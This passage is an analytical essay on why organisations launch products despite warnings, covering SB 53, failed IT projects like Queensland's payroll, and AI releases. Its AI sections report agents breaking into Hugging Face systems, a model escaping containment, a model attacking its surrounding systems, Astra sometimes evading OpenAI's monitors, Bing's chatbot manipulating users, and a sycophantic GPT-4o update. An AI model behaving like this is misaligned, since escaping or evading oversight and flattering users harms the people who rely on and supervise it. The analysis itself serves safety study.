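California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some of the people who might give such warnings. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

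SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the medicine tester, because the company is unlikely to count as a frontier developer and the assistant would harm patients one at a time. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, but a product can be dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it doesn't directly protect someone who shares concerns with an organisation like METR.

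Besides forbidding retaliation, SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, to update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and to share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors therefore receive the reports even if a vice-president would rather keep the subject off the agenda. These requirements should help reduce the mum effect, although in Park's experiment formal channels mattered much less than the manager's reaction.

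The law does much less about the deaf effect. The directors must receive the report, but the law does not require them to delay a release because of it or explain to outsiders why they went ahead. In a monthly update, the company can truthfully tell the employee that it has considered the concern and is taking no action. The employee has then kept their job and delivered the warning without changing the launch date.

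## IT systems that went live with known defects

The medicine company's executives could read the testers' full report in September and still launch in November. Auditors and public inquiries have obtained the minutes and test reports of several large software projects that went badly wrong, and these records show how organisations come to launch after reading such reports.

### What auditors reported

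The estimate that 30–40% of IT projects escalate comes from Keil, Mann and Rai's *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000). They mailed questionnaires to 2,231 American members of an association of information systems auditors, and 579 replied. They asked most of the auditors about a troubled project that kept receiving money or time when the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it, and the rest about a completed project that had gone smoothly.

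Keil and colleagues based their estimate on the 361 auditors who had at least three years' experience and had seen at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 38% of their last five projects had escalated, as had 30% of all the projects in their careers. They also guessed that 38% of IT projects in general escalate. These figures could be too high, because employers may send auditors mainly to projects in trouble, or too low, because companies that employ such auditors may manage their projects better than most.

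Escalation lasted 21 months on average, and the projects that escalated turned out much worse than the smooth ones.

| | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
| Average budget overrun, among projects that had one | 156% | 18% |
| Average delay beyond schedule, among projects that had one | 133% | 22% |

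This comparison is weak evidence of how much harm escalation does, because respondents were asked for projects that had run smoothly. A fairer comparison would be with troubled projects that somebody stopped or redirected early, but the survey did not include any.

The same problem affects the survey's findings about causes. Auditors ticked statements that described the people who had decided to continue. Where those people seemed to think the project had come too far or was too close to the end to quit, the odds of escalation were 21 times higher. The odds were about seven times higher where bad news was concealed or distorted, and about four times higher where people pointed to past spending. But managers of a smooth project have no reason to say it has come too far to quit, because nobody is suggesting they quit, so the remark may be as much a sign of trouble as a cause of it.

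Keil and colleagues also report that programmers' estimates of their progress tend to rise steadily to 90% and then hardly move, so some projects are "90% complete" for half their duration. This makes the completion effect more dangerous in software.

### What IBM promised Queensland

Queensland Health, the government department that ran the Australian state's public hospitals, launched a new payroll system in March 2010 and failed to pay many of its roughly 78,000 staff correctly. The fullest account is the *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* by Chesterman (2013), a retired judge.

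The supplier of the department's old payroll system, LATTICE, was due to stop supporting it in the middle of 2008. The state government wanted one company to replace payroll systems across many departments, and in 2007 it invited bids. IBM proposed using a rostering program called Workbrain to calculate what employees were owed under their pay agreements. It said this would be quicker and cheaper than the usual method, and named companies that it said already used Workbrain this way.

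One group of evaluators called the idea "high risk", and a rival, Accenture, was ahead on the parts of the bid they were scoring. Terry Burns, a contractor helping to run the process, then told the evaluators they were not being fair to all the bids. They rescored the bids, and IBM moved ahead. One evaluator linked the change to an IBM presentation that October, which consisted of diagrams showing how data would pass between Workbrain and the main payroll program. Chesterman found evidence that Burns was partial to IBM.

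The evaluators changed their minds without seeing a working payroll, apparently persuaded by diagrams, a low price and an influential adviser. IBM signed the contract in December 2007 and promised to deliver the hospital payroll by the end of July 2008. By October 2008 it had met none of its targets, and its estimate for the whole programme had risen from A$98 million to A$181 million, close to Accenture's original quote. The government abandoned the wider programme in January 2009 but kept IBM on the hospital payroll.

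IBM gave a kind of demo, though a year after winning the contract. To reassure the department, it offered to show that the system could process the payroll fast enough. The government's contract managers made this a real gate through a contract change that set time limits and would put IBM in default if it missed them. In the December 2008 tests, the Sunday run took 8 hours 34 minutes against a limit of 8 hours, and the Monday run took more than 10 hours against a limit of 6. The government had already extended the deadline more than once. A steering committee now recommended letting IBM "through the gate", arguing that the Monday time would come down.

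This standard was very clear, but the project went on as though IBM had met it. The government's lawyer had been advising the government since August to formally notify IBM of a breach. Senior officials preferred to negotiate, and in June 2009 they agreed to pay IBM another A$9 million.

### How the acceptance standard gave way

The department hired an outside firm, KJ Ross, to run user acceptance testing, in which testers try a system on realistic cases to see whether it is ready for use. The test plan sorted defects into four grades of severity. A Severity 1 defect stopped the whole application or a component from working, and Severity 2 included any error that produced the wrong pay. The system was not supposed to enter or leave this testing until IBM had fixed every Severity 1 and Severity 2 defect.

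Over four rounds, the testers reported 2,422 defects, about a fifth to a quarter of which were duplicates or false alarms. The last round produced 14 Severity 1 and 805 Severity 2 reports. The managers kept the project moving.

| Way of weakening the standard | What they did |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | They let the system into the third round with many Severity 2 defects, and into the fourth with 11. |
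| Regrade the defects | In July 2009, the department, the government's technology agency and IBM agreed to move some Severity 2 defects to Severity 3. |
| Replace the question | In May 2009 the project board agreed to "disregard all current language" about severity and ask only whether a problem had to be solved before launch. |
| Rewrite the rule | A contract change in December 2009 allowed Severity 2 defects if there was a plan to manage them, and declared that the system had passed. |
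| Test less | IBM retested the parts it changed after early 2009 but did not repeat the full system test. Nobody ran the old and new payrolls fully side by side. |
| Postpone the repairs | Payroll staff would deal with the remaining defects after launch, many of them by hand. |

Some of these steps can be sensible. David Manfield, an expert witness, told the inquiry that regrading a defect is generally acceptable if managers document it and the board considers it. A defect may matter less than it first seemed, and a clerk can sometimes correct the errors it causes until a programmer fixes it. But Manfield was very concerned by the scale of the regrading here. A clerk who can handle one workaround may not handle fifty on the same payday.

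IBM also argued that many of the "defects" were features the department had never asked for. Chesterman agreed that the department had explained its needs poorly, and blamed both sides for leaving the project's scope unclear. Whether a fault is a defect or an unrequested feature affects who should pay to fix it, but a nurse's overtime is missing either way.

The medicine company could weaken its gate in the same ways. It could regrade the ten dangerous answers as "unclear wording", or allow the assistant to launch with dangerous answers if there is a plan for them. It could also add a line telling patients to check with a pharmacist and count that as the plan. These steps would reduce the danger only to the extent that patients did check.

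### The warning before launch

In January 2010 Brett Cowan, who managed the testing at KJ Ross, gave the project's managers a final report. About 26 defects in the top two grades were still open. The tests had covered only 60% of the situations the payroll would have to handle, so Cowan expected more problems in the rest. He gave the managers the options of delaying the launch to run a full system test or launching and accepting an unknown number of faults. Manfield told the inquiry he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

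The 26 open defects give too favourable a picture, because IBM had been repairing the defects testers found, but nobody had found or repaired those in the untested situations. If a quarter of the 819 serious reports in the last round were false alarms, and the untested 40% was as faulty as the tested 60% had been, the untested part would have contained very roughly 400 serious defects. The true figure was probably lower, since one repair can remove the same fault in many places, but it could easily have been much higher than 26.

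In their written response to this warning, the managers accepted that launching with open defects carried a risk, but said that delay carried an equal or greater one. An earlier warning, a July 2009 memo for the health minister, never got past two senior managers. By early 2010, though, the people making the decision had the main facts.

### Why the board went ahead

The project board met by telephone at 7 a.m. on March 14, 2010, and approved the launch. Its chair recalled that the board and its advisers had asked each person present for a view, and that nobody objected. The main argument was that LATTICE could fail at any time, leaving the whole workforce unpaid. Board members also worried about exhausted staff, a dispute with IBM and delay costs of about A$1 million a month.

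Burns co-wrote the 2010 risk assessment that recommended the launch. Burns had favoured IBM in 2007 but wrote a briefing note in August 2008 urging the department to consider alternatives, so unbroken loyalty to the original choice doesn't explain the recommendation.

Other officials felt they had run out of choices. Natalie MacDonald, a senior official in the department that managed the IBM contract, said that "it was so far in that you had to actually keep going almost". Her point was that the years spent on the project had left the government no time to prepare an alternative, which is a different argument from the sunk cost fallacy.

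Whether going ahead was also a mistake depends on how likely LATTICE, the old payroll system, was to fail. Suppose its collapse would have done three times as much harm as a bad launch, the new system had an 80% chance of launching badly, and a delay would have fixed the new system. Launching at once was then better only if LATTICE had more than a 27% chance of collapsing during the delay (0.8 divided by 3). The board does not seem to have had any such estimate. Its risk assessment largely repeated a list of LATTICE's weaknesses from September 2007.

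By March 2010 LATTICE had run for 20 months without its supplier's support. If its chance of collapse had been 10% a month, it would have had only about a one in eight chance of lasting that long. This is some evidence that the danger was smaller than the board feared, though new pay agreements were making LATTICE harder to maintain. Janette Jones, who ran the department's payroll, thought it might have survived another six months, but expected a proper restart of the project to take two years. Chesterman concluded that the board should have postponed the launch and arranged better support for LATTICE.

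The first payday went fairly well, partly because, like a demo, it left out the hard cases. The system did not yet have to correct anyone's earlier pay. Those corrections began with the second payday, and by the third, errors were accumulating.

In a statement on a formal apology to health workers, the Queensland Government (2013) said that many had gone without pay for weeks and some had relied on charity. The department eventually got a working payroll, but running it required about 1,000 people, at an estimated cost of A$1.2 billion over eight years.

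### Phoenix and Horizon

Canada's federal government launched the Phoenix pay system in 2016 for about 290,000 public servants, although the managers in charge knew it had serious weaknesses. Tens of thousands of people received too much pay, too little or none. In a 2018 audit, the Auditor General called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. IBM had estimated in 2012 that building and introducing the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The managers removed or postponed functions, reduced testing and cancelled a trial in a single department rather than ask for more money.

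The commitment to Phoenix came from a budget and a promise that the system would save about C$70 million a year. The government had also begun cutting the jobs of pay advisers under the old arrangements, so going back became harder as the launch approached. The audit's explanation does not include an early demo.

The computer company ICL, later absorbed by Fujitsu, built the Horizon system to keep the accounts of British Post Office branches. In 1998 an internal review at ICL found serious faults in the accounting software used at branch counters and raised the possibility of rewriting it, but the company kept it. David McDonnell, one of the reviewers, later told a public inquiry that part of this software was a prototype that had grown into the finished product. If so, the prototype did harm mainly because it stayed in use, whatever impression it had made on an audience.

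The Post Office accepted the Horizon IT system in 1999 with problems still unresolved, including one with the integrity of its accounts. The Post Office and its supplier both had reason to rescue the project, because the government had just cancelled a welfare payment card planned as part of it. When Horizon showed money missing from branches, the Post Office held the people who ran them responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 of them on evidence from the system before a High Court judgment in 2019 found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls.

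A stricter test in 1999 might have prevented some of this harm. But much of it happened because, for many years, the Post Office trusted the software over the people using it, and a gate before launch can't make an organisation believe later reports of harm.

### How Denver changed course

An organisation can reduce its commitment to a project by redirecting it as well as by ending it, and Keil and Montealegre count both as de-escalation in *Cutting Your Losses*. One of their cases is Denver's new airport, which was meant to open in 1993 with an automated system that carried luggage on small carts along miles of track.

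The contractor, BAE Automated Systems, had built a prototype in a Texas warehouse, which helped convince the Denver airport's chief engineer that the idea would work. The full system was far larger and more complicated. In spring 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test, and the machinery damaged bags and scattered clothes in front of them, which made the problem impossible to deny.

Montealegre and Keil divide what happened next into four steps.

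1. **Recognising the problem.** The public failure and repeated delays made it clear that the system was not nearly ready.
2. **Re-examining the plan.** The mayor, Wellington Webb, postponed the opening and brought in outside consultants.
3. **Looking for an alternative.** The consultants advised building a conventional system as a backup.
4. **Carrying out the exit.** In August 1994 Webb ordered the backup, and the airport opened the following February with a much smaller automated system.

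Outsiders are often important in getting an organisation to change course on a troubled project. Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed auditors for *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* and found that senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants usually triggered this de-escalation. No single factor worked every time. Queensland had outside testers and an outside legal adviser, but neither was enough to change its course.

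Denver had some advantages over Queensland. Airports everywhere already used conventional baggage systems, so Webb could order one without asking anyone to trust another new idea. The unopened airport was also losing money every day, whereas Queensland's officials expected a delay to cost more than going live. A torn suitcase is also easier to notice than a wrong dose from the medicine assistant, which might pass unnoticed even in public.

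### Where the demo mattered

The later of the claim's five links fit these cases best. In Queensland, Canada and Britain, people knew about serious problems before the launch, and the organisation found a way to launch anyway. All three had also built up contracts, budgets or public promises that made it harder to stop.

The evidence for the first link, from an early demo to exaggerated belief, is much weaker. A prototype clearly helped win support in Denver, but Denver is also the project that changed course. Horizon's prototype may have left faulty code in the product, which is more an engineering problem than one of belief. In Queensland, a proposal won over the evaluators, and Phoenix's managers were committed to a budget. A written promise can evidently have much of the effect that the claim attributes to a demo.

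The condition of each project's fallback explains more. Queensland had an ageing payroll system, Canada was losing its pay advisers, and Denver could buy ordinary baggage equipment. The medicine company might face a similar problem if the hospital chain closed its pharmacist telephone line in August because the assistant was coming in November. Delaying the launch would then leave patients with nobody to ask, and the executives could argue, perhaps correctly, that launching early was safer. The company could avoid this by asking the hospital chain to keep the line open until the assistant had passed its tests.

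### What failure inquiries cannot show

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so the projects they examine are a very unrepresentative sample. Suppose 100 organisations relax their acceptance standards and ten of the resulting launches go badly wrong. The failure rate is one in ten, but inquiries into those ten failures would find a relaxed standard every time, and readers might conclude that relaxing a standard nearly always leads to disaster. To learn the real rate, researchers would need to follow projects from the start, including those that launched with known defects and did fine.

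Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe what came before. *Health Payroll Commission of Inquiry announced*, which the Queensland Government published months before the hearings began, already called the payroll a failure of the previous government. In a 2013 statement, the Queensland Government then said that the system went live with 2,422 known defects. That figure included every defect testers had reported across all four rounds, even false alarms and faults that IBM had since repaired. The system was in bad shape, but the figure makes the board's decision look even stranger than it was.

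Documents from before the launch are less prone to this problem. Cowan wrote the warning in January 2010, when nobody knew how the launch would go, and the board's fear of a LATTICE collapse was recorded in the same period. Witnesses' accounts of their motives, given three years later, are less reliable. Chesterman complained that many witnesses claimed to have forgotten important events and that some were dishonest. The records are therefore fairly good evidence of what people knew and which rules they changed, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone went ahead because of an earlier commitment.

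## AI products released or held back after early demos

AI developers rarely publish the minutes of release decisions. Outsiders rely on company statements, leaked documents and what employees tell journalists, so these decisions are harder to study than the Queensland payroll case. Listing only bad releases would make every safety gate look weak, so the cases below include products that companies delayed or paused.

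| Product | Early demo | Commitments before the warning | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Watson for Oncology | Quiz-show win, 2011 | Hospital partnerships, advertising | Unsafe advice in test cases | Stayed on sale |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | New GPT model shown in 2022 | Investment in OpenAI | A user's complaint in India | Launched, then restricted |
| GPT-4o, text and images | None known | Launch date | None serious | Launched after compressed tests |
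| GPT-4o, voice | Live on launch day, 2024 | Promise to subscribers | Rare imitation of users' voices | Delayed |
| Microsoft's Recall | Public event, 2024 | Launch date, new laptops | Outsiders extracted private data | Delayed by most of a year |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None known | Little | Testers' unease | Released, withdrawn within days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | None in OpenAI's account | Very large spending | Dangerous hacking ability | Partly paused, then released |

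Watson comes closest to the predicted sequence. Most of the other cases lack at least one step, and the two big public demos of 2024 were followed by delays.

### From a quiz show to cancer treatment

IBM built Watson to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in February 2011 it beat two of the show's champions on television. Unlike the medicine assistant's demo, this was a real contest with questions IBM had not chosen. But the game suited the machine, because every clue had one agreed answer, usually in Watson's stored documents. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment, by contrast, works from incomplete records, and specialists often disagree about which is best.

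By the end of 2013 IBM was working with two leading American cancer centres, MD Anderson in Houston and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. MD Anderson shelved its project without bringing it into routine use, after spending what University of Texas auditors later found to be about $62 million.

The New York partnership produced Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. In July 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from 2017 that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the system largely on invented patients. In one test case, the patient was already bleeding heavily, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. IBM kept selling the product, which it said it had improved. STAT did not report that any patient was harmed, and doctors made the final decisions.

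Watson's quiz-show win did a lot to persuade people that it could practise medicine, and IBM used the win heavily in its advertising. But the presentations came six years later, when IBM had contracts and an expensive health business to protect, and its managers may have sincerely believed that doctors would catch the errors. Nobody can say how much of the reluctance to withdraw the product came from the quiz-show win.

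### Bill Gates's biology exam and the Bing launch

In 2022 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for college credit, without being trained for its questions. He expected this to take two or three years. According to GeekWire, OpenAI did it in a few months with a version of GPT that got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. An outside expert judged that it also did extremely well on the written questions. Gates called the experience "stunning" and the technology the most important advance since the graphical user interface.

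This demo provided better evidence than most because the audience picked the task and an outsider assessed the answers. But it covered biology and showed almost nothing about how the model would respond to someone who argued with it for an hour.

The exam probably did not cause Microsoft to launch its Bing chatbot. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020, and the company had first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Gates and chief executive Satya Nadella that he was very worried about Google's lead in training AI models.

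Another demo of the model probably mattered more. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice-president in charge of search, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer, and that seeing it inspired the team to explore how Bing could use it. The early demo therefore helped to start the product, but it is much less clear whether it also made anyone discount a warning.

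Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and, when threatened with a report, replied that nobody would listen. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what users saw in February.

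Microsoft appears to have launched the new Bing despite a warning, but this depends on which model Gupta was using, which nobody appears to have established publicly. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it began testing in India in late 2020. If Gupta used one of those models, the complaint was about a different model from the one in the new Bing. However, *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, reports that Microsoft also tested an unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

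There is also no sign that the complaint reached the people who decided on the launch. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the exchange, observed that the Microsoft representative who replied had no idea what was going on. A company can overlook a support forum post even if no one is attached to a demo.

After Roose's conversation, Scott said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but a small public trial in India seems to have turned up the same behaviour months earlier. Microsoft addressed the problem by limiting the length of conversations, because long ones appeared to confuse the model. If somebody had passed Gupta's complaint to the Bing team, the team could have made that change before the launch with very little effort.

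### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first and the safety team had then squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

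OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been squeezed and the company should not do it this way again. Several details support OpenAI's side. The team rehearsed for weeks beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready. In April it also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

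The single week also covered only part of the safety work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March until late June. The model tested as low risk in three of the four catastrophic risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed release at medium or below.

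The model passed, as employees had expected, so the executives had no serious warning to discount. The fixed launch date still made the gate less able to catch any problem, since OpenAI had warned its internal safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. The fallback would have helped only if a week of testing was long enough to reveal the fault. The case shows the effect of a launch date, but no early demo is known to have led OpenAI to set it.

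### Two public demos that led to delays

OpenAI gave a live demo of GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation on the day it launched the model, and said subscribers would start to get this voice mode within weeks. In June it postponed the first trial by a month. A small group of subscribers received voice mode at the end of July, and most of the rest in September.

By then, outside testers had found that the model, in rare cases, unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and then carried on in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI restricted the model to a few approved voices and added a second program to cut off any others. In the company's own tests, that program caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests to identify people by their voices. The released version correctly refused 98% of such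 requests, compared with 83% for an early version. These figures don't show how much of the improvement OpenAI made during the delay.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* attributes the voice mode's delay to safety tests. In June, OpenAI had said that it wanted the model to get better at detecting and refusing some kinds of content, and that it needed to prepare its computers for millions of users. A shortage of computing capacity would have delayed the release even if the voice mode had been safe.

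Microsoft's Recall is a clearer case. On May 20, 2024, Microsoft demonstrated this Windows feature, which took a picture of the user's screen every few seconds so that people could search for anything they had seen. It was due on June 18 as a selling point of a new range of laptops. Within weeks, security researchers with early versions showed that an intruder could easily copy this record, which might include passwords and private messages. Microsoft first promised to turn the feature off by default and protect the data better. On June 13, it withdrew Recall from the release. It gave testers a new version that November and released it to the general public in April 2025.

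Microsoft held Recall back even though it had a persuasive demo, a release date, and hardware on its way to the shops. The pressure to do so came mainly from outsiders, who could examine the feature because Microsoft had announced it early. OpenAI had a similar experience that May, when it withdrew one of its voices a few days after its voice demo because the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. A public demo makes a company's promises harder to break, but it also gives critics a chance to find faults before release. A private demo to executives creates the commitment without giving outside critics that chance.

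Both delays also caused fairly little disruption, because the laptops went on sale without Recall and GPT-4o was already available for text and images. The medicine company could get some of the same advantage by preparing a version of its assistant that answers questions about opening hours and prescriptions but not about doses. Its executives could then keep the November date and still hold back the dangerous part.

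### The update that testers disliked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT is the clearest example of a company hearing a warning and going ahead, though OpenAI had hardly any commitment to the update. The version released on April 25 flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its account that May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's standard tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

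OpenAI's update was one of many routine ones, with no known early demo or announced date, so the company probably had little to lose by waiting. The case shows that enthusiasm can outweigh a warning even without escalation of commitment. The small trial may have worked a little like a demo, since people who enjoy a conversation are poorly placed to notice that the model is agreeing with them too much. OpenAI withdrew the update easily by restoring the previous version.

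### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's statements describe a more complicated order of events than the company pausing a training run in August 2026 because its new model, Astra, had received a "Critical" risk rating.

- **July.** OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during an internal test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI immediately halted some research in which models could run code or use the internet. At some point in the following weeks, it also paused part of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks.
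- **August 7.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
- **August 18.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and said that the largest planned run was still on hold.
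- **August 28.** OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.
- **September 1.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.
- **September 3.** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The August 18 statement cites both the break-in and the early findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down, while the September statement links the two-week pause to the break-in. The large run was back under way four days before OpenAI confirmed the rating. A test result therefore contributed to the slowdown, but it came after a real attack on another company.

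OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. It requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra while its rating was still uncertain, the opposite of what the Queensland board did with its defects. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, quotes OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

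OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The slowdown came at a bad time for the company. *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese report for the business news outlet Yicai, cites accounts that investors were disappointed with its growth. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and its rival Anthropic was growing much faster.

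OpenAI's delay of several weeks is good evidence against a strong version of the claim that early demos weaken later safety gates. OpenAI had far more invested in its next model than the medicine company has in its assistant, and it still slowed down. But a short delay is much easier to accept than a cancellation, and this one does not show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had needed another year.

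Whether Astra was safe enough to release in September is a separate question. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient by its own standard.

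OpenAI stated in its safety documents that it released Astra because it had reduced the risk enough. The TechRadar headline for *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a different motive, that OpenAI released the model anyway "because it took 'years of research and big bets'". This would be a sunk cost argument if executives had reasoned that way, but only the words about research and bets are a quotation, and TechRadar supplied the "because". People also mention years of work when they are proud of a product.

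Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped a restricted environment on September 20 (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*).

### Competition, revenue and sincere belief

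Competition explains the timing of several releases better than any demo does. Scott was worried about Google three years before OpenAI showed Microsoft its new model. After the Bing launch, Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. When it released Astra, OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

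Rivalry can also weaken a promise to stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic withdrew this pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. This argument is about future consequences, so a company could make it before investing anything, but it is also very convenient for a company that has already invested a lot.

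Competition explains the pauses less well, unless companies also compete to look careful. Nolan thinks they do, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and a company that ignored them might have had trouble keeping its researchers. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

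Revenue can also favour either release or delay. It gave IBM a reason to keep selling Watson, but gave Microsoft a reason to delay Recall, because businesses do not want laptops that leak their secrets. The share of the harm that a company counts, w in the earlier formula, is likely to be high when the victims are customers who can see the danger and refuse to buy. It may be much lower for the medicine assistant, whose harm is harder to trace.

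The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that managers sincerely believed the product was ready, because the claim itself says that a demo strengthens that belief. OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass its tests in 2024, and in 2025 the company trusted measurements that looked good. If these beliefs came from sound evidence, there was no bias to correct, but if they came from watching an impressive demo, the claim would be right even though everyone was sincere. Telling the difference would require knowing what the same people believed before the demo, or what colleagues who missed it thought.

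The Decoder also raises the possibility that OpenAI's managers thought the catastrophic risks of current models, including GPT-4o, were exaggerated. People who believe that will treat a safety test as a formality whether or not they have seen a demo or spent any money.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) offer normalisation of deviance as an explanation that does not depend on greed or attachment to a product. In this process, an organisation gradually comes to accept a breach of its safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

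Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On the night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. By then, managers expected the engineers to show that a launch was unsafe, rather than requiring evidence that it was safe. They overruled the engineers, and all seven astronauts died.

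Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind such a drift, and argue that all four operate at AI developers.

1. **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so the people asking for caution have to prove their case.
2. **False assurance from past success.** Each release without a disaster seems to confirm that the tests are good enough.
3. **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart, so important information fails to reach the people with authority, even when nobody hides it.
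4. **Weak independent oversight.** Developers write the standards, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

The second mechanism is partly a mistake about probability. If one release in 20 caused a disaster, a company would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without one (0.95^10). That record should therefore reassure the company only slightly, and even less if each new model can do things the last one could not.

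Normalisation and escalation make different predictions. Escalation depends on somebody having invested in a project, so a fresh reviewer should be less affected. Normalisation carries over between products, so it would influence even a reviewer who had never seen a demo and had no stake in the launch. It also predicts that standards will fall over a series of uneventful releases and tighten after an accident.

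OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits part of this prediction. Before July, it monitored only some of its training and testing that involved tools, concentrating on the work it considered riskiest. After the break-in, it required monitoring for all such work on its stronger models. The online commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively, before there's any absurd loss of control events." But the earlier gap could have been an ordinary oversight. Showing normalisation would require evidence that OpenAI had seen smaller escapes and become used to them.

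Published standards are difficult to compare over time. In 2024 OpenAI could release only models that it scored "medium" or below, and in 2026 it released Astra, which it rated "Critical". The 2024 score measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2026 rating measured what the model could do if someone had full access to it. Astra with its safeguards might have scored "medium" under the old rule, but OpenAI's safety overview gives no such score, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard fell.

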